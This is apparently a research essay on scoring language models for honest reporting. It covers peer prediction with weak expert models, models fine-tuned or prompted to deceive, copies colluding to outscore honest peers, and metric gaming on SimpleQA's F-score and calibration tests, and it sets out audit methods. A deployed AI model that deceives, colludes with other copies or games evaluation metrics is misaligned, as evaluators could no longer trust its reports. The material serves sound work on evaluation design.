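If B is honest, A's honest report has the lower penalty in both cases, because it produces the forecast that A believes. The same holds for B if A is honest. Both being honest is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing its reports while the other stays honest.

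But if B calls every program sound, A does best by doing the same, so this is an equilibrium too. Each model's average penalty is then 0.023, lower than the 0.15 when both are honest, and the evaluator learns nothing about the programs.

### Using many questions

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes the reward for agreement that doesn't depend on the question. As in the homework example, the score is the rate at which two reports agree on the same question minus the rate at which they agree across unrelated questions, but here neither report is a trusted reference. If A and B report honestly, they agree on 76% of programs, and their reports on unrelated programs would match 68% of the time, so each scores 0.08. If both always say "sound", both rates are 100% and each scores 0.

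This payment rule also rewards effort. If two reviewers are each right with probability p, their expected pay is proportional to (2p − 1)². On average, reviewers who are 90% accurate earn four times as much as those who are 70% accurate, and those who guess earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no reviewer earns more in any other equilibrium.

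Whether honesty is the best choice still depends on what the other models do. If B reverses every verdict, an honest A scores −0.08 and would score 0.08 by reversing its own verdicts too. If B always says "sound", A scores zero whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to do the work.

A mechanism is *dominantly truthful* if honesty maximizes a participant's expected score regardless of the others' strategies. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) achieves this by scoring two participants, A and B, on the mutual information between their reports. This requires many similar questions. By the data-processing inequality, A cannot increase that information by altering its own reports, even if B has altered B's. When B reverses every verdict, an honest A still scores 0.08. *Dominantly Truthful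 Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) reduces the number of questions required.

The guarantee allows ties, though. If B always says "sound", A scores zero whatever its strategy. If both reverse every verdict, they get the same scores as if both were honest. Kong and Schoenebeck show that a mechanism designed without prior knowledge of how the answers are distributed cannot, in general, score honest reporting higher than a consistent relabeling. An evaluator would need at least a few known answers to tell the two apart.

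### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to free-text answers. They adapted a mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu had proposed in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023). Several models, the *participants*, answer a question. In each round one participant is the *source* and another is the *target*, and a separate model, the *expert*, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source earns

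ln P(target's answer given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 1% to 4%, the source scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.5%, the source scores about -0.69. The formula is the same as GEM's, but with another model's unverified answer in place of the reference. Participants take turns in both roles, and each participant's score combines its results as a source.

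The expert reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question, and the evaluator measures the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact words. The expert doesn't have to judge which answer is right. The method also gives the expert a log score for its predictions, so training an expert on this score would reward honest probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are distributed. They also state that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward, but they prove this only for participants. Experts would do better if every participant gave the same predictable answer, because the log score would then reach its maximum of zero.

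A second theorem covers agents whose beliefs differ, within limits, if there are enough participants and experts. Suppose a question has four possible answers, one participant's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than a factor of about 2.7, and different agents' probabilities never differ by more than that factor. For a 95% chance that no misreport gains more than 0.1 per comparison, the theorem's condition requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, and free text has far more than four possible answers. Both theorems also assume that experts report well-founded probabilities, which a very small language model may not have. The theorems therefore give little support to the experimental results.

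### Can a weak expert judge a strong model?

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the answer keys. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

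The scores came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive, so an answer could score well by resembling those of the honest majority. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama. The experiment therefore shows that the method can undo deliberate deception, but not that it makes a normal model more honest.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest from deceptive versions of the same model. They found that the scores did this better with smaller experts, including when the participants had 27 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the smallest expert. AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. The pattern held for Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which had learned to give misleading answers from training on human approval rather than from a prompt.

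Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so the source adds little. If an expert gives the target's answer a probability of 80%, the source can score at most ln 1.25, or 0.22. If a weak expert gives it 10%, the source can score up to 2.3, so the scores for a helpful answer and a misleading one can differ more.

However, detecting deception is different from detecting errors. Qiu and colleagues also tested how well answers' scores correlated with their correctness, for four participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

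| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no label, but that explains only a small part. A normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with the label. The comparison also cannot turn a positive relationship negative.

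The size gap does not reliably predict success either. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest one scored higher on 79% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one, but only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one. When scores were averaged by subject, their correlation with accuracy was high in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), near zero in the humanities (0.02), and negative in general knowledge (−0.56).

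I think the results support the claim that small experts can often tell a model that is trying to mislead from one that isn't, even when both models are much larger than the experts. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. The questions also had known answers that ordinary models can often get right, so the experiments don't test knowledge beyond human reach.

Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. That is sensible given these figures, but the method then still needs some answer keys. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on the full set of questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for an AI judge to grade one model.

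### Training on agreement

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a similar score for a different purpose. Three small models solve a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier solutions, and the last solution serves as the reference. Each earlier model then computes r, the amount by which its own solution raises the log probability it gives to the reference. It trains on its own solution with a weight of

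1 / (1 + e^(r/3))

A solution with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 gets 0.73, so a higher score means a smaller update. The formula trains a model to repeat what it wrote, most strongly when its solution did least to predict the reference. This is the opposite of the usual peer-prediction incentive, in which a higher score brings a larger reward. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the larger updates as corrections.

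Accuracy still rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, most of it in the first few rounds of training. On the easiest set, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 85.8% to 90.2%, while training on majority-vote answers brought it to 86.9%. The models trained on the test problems, without the answers. No comparison kept the three-model setup while weighting all solutions equally, so the gains may come from seeing other models' work rather than from the score.

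### Shared errors, common beliefs and collusion

Language models learn from similar data, so they often make the same mistakes, and a model that has learned the correct answers may score higher by repeating those mistakes. Suppose a test has yes/no questions about health, with each answer equally common. A popular belief is right on 60% of them, and every other model has learned it. One model has learned both the correct answers and the popular belief.

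| Report | Agreement, same question | Agreement, unrelated | Difference | Expected log payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| The popular belief | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that each participant has one private answer and can only report it or alter it. The informed model has a second piece of information, and that is the one that predicts its peers' answers.

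Students grading essays could all base their grades on length or formatting, which takes no effort and produces near-perfect agreement. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that when participants share a low-effort signal like this, no mechanism that relies only on their reports, with no information about how the signals are distributed, can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward.

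Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can help an expert predict less-informed ones, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This can restore the incentive to answer honestly when answers are free text. The informed model could write "no, although most people think so", which is true and would earn the full 0.69 because it lets the expert predict the other answers perfectly. The model can't do this if the format allows only "yes" or "no", and it isn't rewarded for the extra clause if the expert doesn't use it.

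Another concern is that peer prediction might only measure resemblance to the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and smaller experts were still better at telling the two groups apart. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but models from different companies can still share a misconception.

Copies of one model could also coordinate without communicating, because they are likely to think of the same lie. In groups of four Llama copies with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive copies had instructions to write convincing false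 answers but had no instructions to agree on one, so deliberate collusion could be harder to resist. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone, and leave collusion to future work.

Gao and colleagues propose a simpler repair, in which a trusted evaluator checks a random share of the reports and pays participants for agreeing with the check. Participants receive a fixed amount for the rest. Honesty is then each participant's best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every applicable peer-prediction mechanism they knew of, this requires fewer checks than combining the mechanism with the same kind of checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. An evaluator who already has known answers for choosing an expert could use them for these checks instead. However, the checks must be reliable on the kind of question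 that matters, and participants must not be able to tell which questions will be checked.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a model to report what it knows about things its developers cannot observe, such as a flaw that an engineer checking a program would miss.

The impossibility result by Friedl and colleagues is that even perfect marks during training can't guarantee an honest model. It applies when developers have no way to prefer one optimal model over another, and it doesn't give the probability that training will go wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals instead of judging its behavior. A second, stronger result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally is dishonest, because the highest-scoring answers include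 the mistakes.

These theorems describe an evaluator who marks answers against its own best guess, so they don't apply directly to peer prediction. But Friedl and colleagues also prove more generally that if two goals make the same behavior optimal throughout training, a model may learn the wrong one and pursue it later. Saying what it believes and saying what best predicts the other models' answers are two such goals. They can favor the same answers when the other models' errors are unpredictable, but not when those models share a misconception. If training includes questions like the yes/no health questions, the score favors the second goal over the first.

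Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't remove this risk, because they take the participants' goals as given and apply only to answers that will be scored. Peer prediction needs no answer key, so a developer could keep scoring answers after release. Continued scoring would give the model a reason to be honest only if it still aimed for a high score.

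## What the metrics have in common, and how to audit a new one

The table lists the honest report and the highest-scoring misreport for each of the nine kinds of metric covered so far. For free text, an honest report includes the model's confidence in each claim.

| Metric | Report | Honest report | Best misreport | Evidence | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answer or abstention | Abstain when unsure | Always guess | Proof; comparisons of released models | Deduct points for errors |
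| Stated penalty for errors | Answer or abstention | Answer only above the threshold | None, though models often ignore the threshold | Proof; prompted and trained models | Ask for a confidence and apply the threshold outside the model |
| Training reward for confidence | Answer and confidence | Best answer with the believed probability | Nonsense with zero confidence, if calibration counts for too much | Proof; trained models | Correctness minus the Brier score |
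| Expected calibration error | Probabilities | Believed probabilities | The average accuracy every time | Proof; worked examples | A truthful calibration measure, plus the Brier score |
| Truthful calibration measures | Probabilities | Believed probabilities | None, if answers are fixed and outcomes independent | Proof; tests on image models | Use the Brier score when outcomes are related |
| Leaderboard rank | Probabilities | Believed probabilities | Exaggerate when behind, hedge when ahead | Proof; accounts from human contestants | One main entry per developer; a lottery |
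| Human votes | Text | Claims with their doubts | Confident claims that voters can't check | Trained models; one released model | Score checkable claims separately |
| AI judges | Text | Claims with their doubts | Polished prose and tricks aimed at the judge | Rewritten texts; trained models | Measure information shared with the reference |
| Peer prediction | Answer | What the model believes | A misconception that the peers share | Worked example; models told to deceive | Check a random share of the answers |

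Models trained on the metric learned to misreport in only three of these rows: confidence rewards, human votes and AI judges. For most of the others, the evidence shows that misreporting would score better, but not that a model would learn to misreport.

### Where the gains come from

Some formats give a model no way to express doubt, including those that accept only a bare answer and score it by accuracy or with a penalty for errors. Asking for a probability helps, but asking more questions doesn't.

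Sampling noise creates a different incentive to misreport. Calibration measures count chance mismatches between reported probabilities and outcomes as error, so misreporting can improve the score by cancelling or hiding those mismatches. Larger test sets usually reduce this gain.

Combining scores can reward misreporting even when each score is proper, as with a prize for first place, a ratio or a square root. An auditor can check for this by changing one report and seeing whether the change affects how much the other reports count, which it doesn't in an average with fixed weights.

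Evaluators also make mistakes that a model can exploit. Voters overlook errors, AI judges fall for tricks, answer keys contain wrong answers, and peers share misconceptions. More training can make the problem worse because it gives the model more chances to find these mistakes. An auditor can look for them by checking a random sample of outputs more carefully than the evaluator did.

In the remaining cases, the report changes the outcome or its consequences. A forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a high score can lead to restrictions. The nonsense answer with zero confidence is another such case, because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts. An auditor can look for these cases by asking what would have happened if the report had been different.

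### Auditing the F-score on SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA and summarized each model's results with an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions the model gets right, and the share of attempted questions it gets right. With c correct answers, a attempts and N questions,

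F = 2c/(N + a)

The report is an answer or an abstention. The honest report is harder to specify. Wei and colleagues write that an ideal model wouldn't attempt questions when it isn't confident of the answer, but they don't define "confident". The example below uses 50% confidence as the threshold, since they mention that level when discussing the metric's weakness.

To find the best response, suppose a model considers answering one more question, with a probability p of being right. Its expected score changes from 2c/(N + a) to 2(c + p)/(N + a + 1). This is an increase if

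p > c/(N + a) = F/2

A model with an F-score of 0.4 therefore gains from any guess more than 20% likely to be right, and one with a score of 0.1 gains from any guess above 5%. Under the penalty rule, these thresholds correspond to losing a quarter of a point and about a twentieth of a point per error. The metric thus penalizes wrong guesses most lightly for the least knowledgeable models.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a similar rule for the F1 score used to grade classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The best threshold is half the highest F1 score the classifier can reach. They also showed that a classifier that can't tell items apart does best by labeling all of them positive. Likewise, a model with a 1% chance of answering each SimpleQA question correctly would maximize its F-score by answering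 all of them.

The size of the gain depends on how likely the model's answers are to be correct. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model assigns its answer a 95% probability of being correct on 200 of them, 40% on another 200, 25% on another 200, and 5% on the last 400. The table shows the expected results if these probabilities are well calibrated, with the net score in percentage points.

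| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at 95% | 190 | 10 | 0.317 | 18 |
| Those at 40% or more | 270 | 130 | 0.386 | 14 |
| Those at 25% or more | 320 | 280 | 0.400 | 4 |
| All | 340 | 660 | 0.340 | −32 |

A model that answers only when it is at least 50% sure gets an F-score of 0.317. If it also answers 400 questions that it will probably get wrong, its F-score rises to 0.400, but it makes 28 times as many errors.

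The best response also depends on the rest of the test. If the evaluator adds 1,000 easy questions that the model is certain to get right, the threshold rises to about 37%, and the model should now decline the questions at 25%, even though those questions have not changed. Lipton and colleagues describe the same effect for classifiers.

### What the benchmark's creators say about it

Wei and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and credit Adam Kalai with pointing it out. They describe it as an incentive to guess when the model is at least 50% sure. A guess above 50% does always raise the expected score, but the threshold above which guessing helps is that high only for a model with a perfect score. The eight models they tested had F-scores between 0.082 and 0.448, so their thresholds were between about 4% and 22%. A reader of the warning might miss that the metric also encourages many guesses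 that are probably wrong.

The F-score remains in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrected errors in the benchmark and reduced it to 1,000 questions but kept the F-score. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of language models, also uses it and describes abstention as "neither free nor fatal". That is accurate, but the size of the penalty for an abstention depends on the model's score.

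### Repairing the F-score

Wei and colleagues themselves suggest deducting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. In the 1,000-question example, with a one-point penalty, answering only the questions at 95% gives the highest net score. Adding easy questions wouldn't change this, because each answer now affects only the points for its own question.

The repair would also change the ranking of real models. The table uses the results Haas and colleagues published for 13 models, with ranks in parentheses.

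| Model | Attempted | Right | F-score | Guessing pays above | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.6 (1) | 27.8% | 11.7 (1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.8% | 39.9 (4) | 20.0% | −19.7 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 28.3 (7) | 14.2% | 2.9 (4) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 24.6 (9) | 12.3% | −5.8 (5) |
| o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0% | 23.4 (10) | 11.7% | −50.5 (12) |

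The F-score improves on accuracy, which would rank o4-mini above both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 Mini, but it still rewards a lot of guessing. If Claude Opus 4 had answered every question it declined and got 20% of them right, its F-score would have risen from 28.3 to 32.1, while its net score would have fallen from 2.9 to −35.8.

The results that Kalai and colleagues published for the original SimpleQA allow a rough check of the threshold on real models. Without instructions, GPT-5-mini had an F-score of 0.234, so guessing should have helped only if more than 11.7% of the extra answers were right. When told to guess, it got about 9.4% of them right, and its F-score fell to 0.220. Claude Opus 4.5 started at about 0.44, which gives a threshold of 22%. At least 27% of its extra answers were right, and its F-score rose to at least 0.46. Both results are consistent with the threshold, but they don't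 show whether a model would learn to guess if developers trained it on the F-score.

A fixed penalty requires someone to choose its size, which Wei and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". It also doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt. Under the grading instructions Haas and colleagues use, an answer followed by "but I'm not sure" gets the same grade as the answer alone. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted.

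A more complete fix is to ask the model for a best guess and a confidence, as Wei and colleagues did in a separate calibration experiment, and score correctness minus the Brier score. In the 1,000-question example, honest answers and confidences average 0.226 points per question, while claiming certainty every time averages −0.32. The evaluator no longer has to choose a threshold, but the score also depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence.

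### Testing a metric in practice

An auditor can use algebra to find the incentive to misreport in a formula as simple as the F-score. For a more complicated metric, the auditor can find the incentive by simulation and then test whether real models respond to it.

1. Create a simulated reporter with known beliefs, and draw the outcomes from those beliefs. The honest report is then known exactly, without any need to measure what a language model believes. The auditor should try reporters who know a lot and a little, and outcomes that are independent and related.

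2. Search for the report with the best average score. Simple strategies are a good start: always answering, always abstaining, stating one probability throughout, rounding to 0 or 1, moving every probability toward one half, and giving nonsense answers with zero confidence. A program can then search for others.

3. Compare the gain with the noise by scoring the honest and strategic reports on the same simulated outcomes. In the F-score example, the whole gain of 0.083 is about seven times the standard deviation of the difference. The last part of it, from answering the questions at 25%, is only 0.014, less than twice its standard deviation of 0.008. A standard significance test on a single simulated run would miss it about half the time, so the auditor needs to average over many runs. Repeating the comparison with more questions shows whether the gain comes from sampling noise.

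4. Prompt or train a real model on the metric, and predict beforehand how its reports should change. The auditor should measure that change directly, since a higher score could also come from better answers. A second model, trained on a metric known to reward honesty, serves as a control.

For the F-score, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same set of hard questions, adding easy questions for one copy and nearly impossible ones for the other. If the copies learn to maximize the F-score, the one with the easy questions should abstain more on the shared set. With a fixed penalty, the best response to the shared questions would be the same for both. The copy with nearly impossible questions might instead abstain more, as in the collapse Che and colleagues observed, but that is the opposite of what maximizing the F-score would produce.

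The table gives the possible results of an audit and other explanations for each.

| Simulation | Real model | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a gain | Changes as predicted | The incentive affects this model | The prompt's wording, or training in general, caused the change |
| Finds a gain | Doesn't change | The model didn't find or use the misreport | Training was too short, or the model never tried the misreport |
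| Finds no gain | Score rises but answers don't improve | The search missed a misreport | The grader doesn't follow the formula used in the simulation |
| Finds no gain | Doesn't change | The metric may be safe | The search was too narrow, or noise hid the gain |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because a metric can pass just by being noisy, as in the manipulation tests by Xu and colleagues. An auditor can avoid this by setting a limit on the acceptable gain in advance and passing the metric only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the limit is 0.01 and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.03, the test is inconclusive.

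Simulations can also make a metric look safer than it is. The simulated reporter's beliefs are correct by construction, while real models are often overconfident and tend to make related errors. For example, a simulation with independent outcomes would reveal no flaw in the averaged two-bin calibration error, but a model can lower that error by misreporting on two versions of the same question.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

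A forecaster who knows nothing can pass some tests, which is a separate problem from whether an informed forecaster gains by hiding what they know. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that an uninformed forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events, provided they see each outcome before making the next forecast and can choose forecasts at random.

The forecaster has to randomize, because an opponent who knows a fixed forecasting rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Randomizing prevents this as long as the opponent can't predict the forecaster's random choices.

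*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. Each day, an opponent chooses the weather and the forecaster chooses one of N evenly spaced probabilities. After T days, the forecaster's loss is the calibration error.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then state the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest allowed value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error, and chance adds at most ½√(N/T) on average. After N³ days, the total is at most 1/N, so the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might use.

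John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games where players can randomize. If a player can achieve a certain result against any opposing strategy by knowing that strategy in advance, the player also has a single strategy that achieves it against all of them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy. With ten allowed probabilities, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 0.1, whatever the weather. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

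*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends this result from calibration to other tests that pass or fail a forecaster based on the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose that someone who reports the true probabilities will pass such a test with a probability of at least 95%, whatever process generates the outcomes. The same argument then applies, with the chance of passing in place of the calibration error. A forecaster who knew the process could pass by reporting its probabilities, so a random strategy exists that passes about as often on every possible sequence, without any knowledge of the process.

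*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains what this means for someone hiring an expert. Suppose a client pays $1 for forecasts and charges $10 if the forecasts fail the test. A real expert fails 5% of the time, so she expects to earn 50 cents. An uninformed forecaster who uses the random strategy expects to earn about the same, so the contract attracts both.

Adding more tests of this kind doesn't solve the problem. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* describes how a forecaster can pass every calibration test on a list at once, even if the list is infinite. Olszewski and Sandroni show that choosing the test at random doesn't solve it either if the forecaster knows the probability of each test being chosen. Truthful calibration measures are also vulnerable, since a forecaster can keep the subsampled smooth calibration error low whatever the outcomes. Haghtalab and colleagues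 count this as an advantage, but for an auditor it means that a low error isn't evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the outcomes.

These strategies require feedback on outcomes during the test, which most language-model benchmarks don't provide. Without that feedback, a model with no information can't guarantee a good calibration score, though one with information only about its average accuracy can still get one.

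### Ways around the limit

The simplest response is to use the Brier score instead of a pass/fail test, as Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* recommends. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a *refinement* part, which is the score that would remain if the evaluator replaced each stated probability with the observed frequency for that group of forecasts. A forecaster can always make the calibration part small, but a low refinement part requires separating likely events from unlikely ones. This is why honest forecasts had the better Brier score in the earlier ten-bin example, despite their higher calibration error. Measuring the calibration part with a different rule doesn't help, because *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that guaranteed calibration carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule.

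No fixed Brier score separates experts from everyone else, because the score also depends on how predictable the events are. An auditor therefore needs another forecaster for comparison. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, show that comparison can expose a forecaster who knows nothing. Their *cross-calibration* test groups events by the combination of forecasts they received. If one forecaster repeatedly says 20% when another says 60%, the observed frequency for those events can't match both. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. When such an expert is present, an uninformed forecaster fails for all but a small set of possible processes, though "small" is meant topologically and doesn't imply that those processes are improbable.

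Cross-calibration needs a lot of data, because two forecasters with ten bins each create 100 groups. A test with 1,000 questions would average only ten per group. Feinberg and Stewart also describe a method that needs no groups. It compares the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes, which is equivalent to comparing total log scores. With either method, the auditor should include a forecaster known to be well informed, such as a group of human experts, and collect all the forecasts at the same time so that no one can copy.

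Another option is to accept a test that real experts fail in rare cases. In *Mostly Calibrated*, Feinberg and Lambert (2011) built a calibration test that an uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing. An expert fails it only for a set of processes that is small in the same topological sense.

Olszewski and Sandroni's solution requires the forecaster to hand over a complete theory, which states a probability after every possible history and not only after the one that occurs. They prove that no random strategy can pass their test on every sequence, but they don't claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail it. They also point out that if the forecaster can narrow the true process down to a finite list, however long, then for every test there is a strategy that will almost certainly pass.

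Human experts can't write down what they would forecast after every possible history, but an auditor can get closer to that with an AI model by running copies of it on invented histories. In the earlier three-question blocks, for example, an auditor could give two copies the same history except for a reversed coin flip. If their next forecasts differ even though the flip has no bearing on the event, the model may be correcting its record instead of reporting what it believes.
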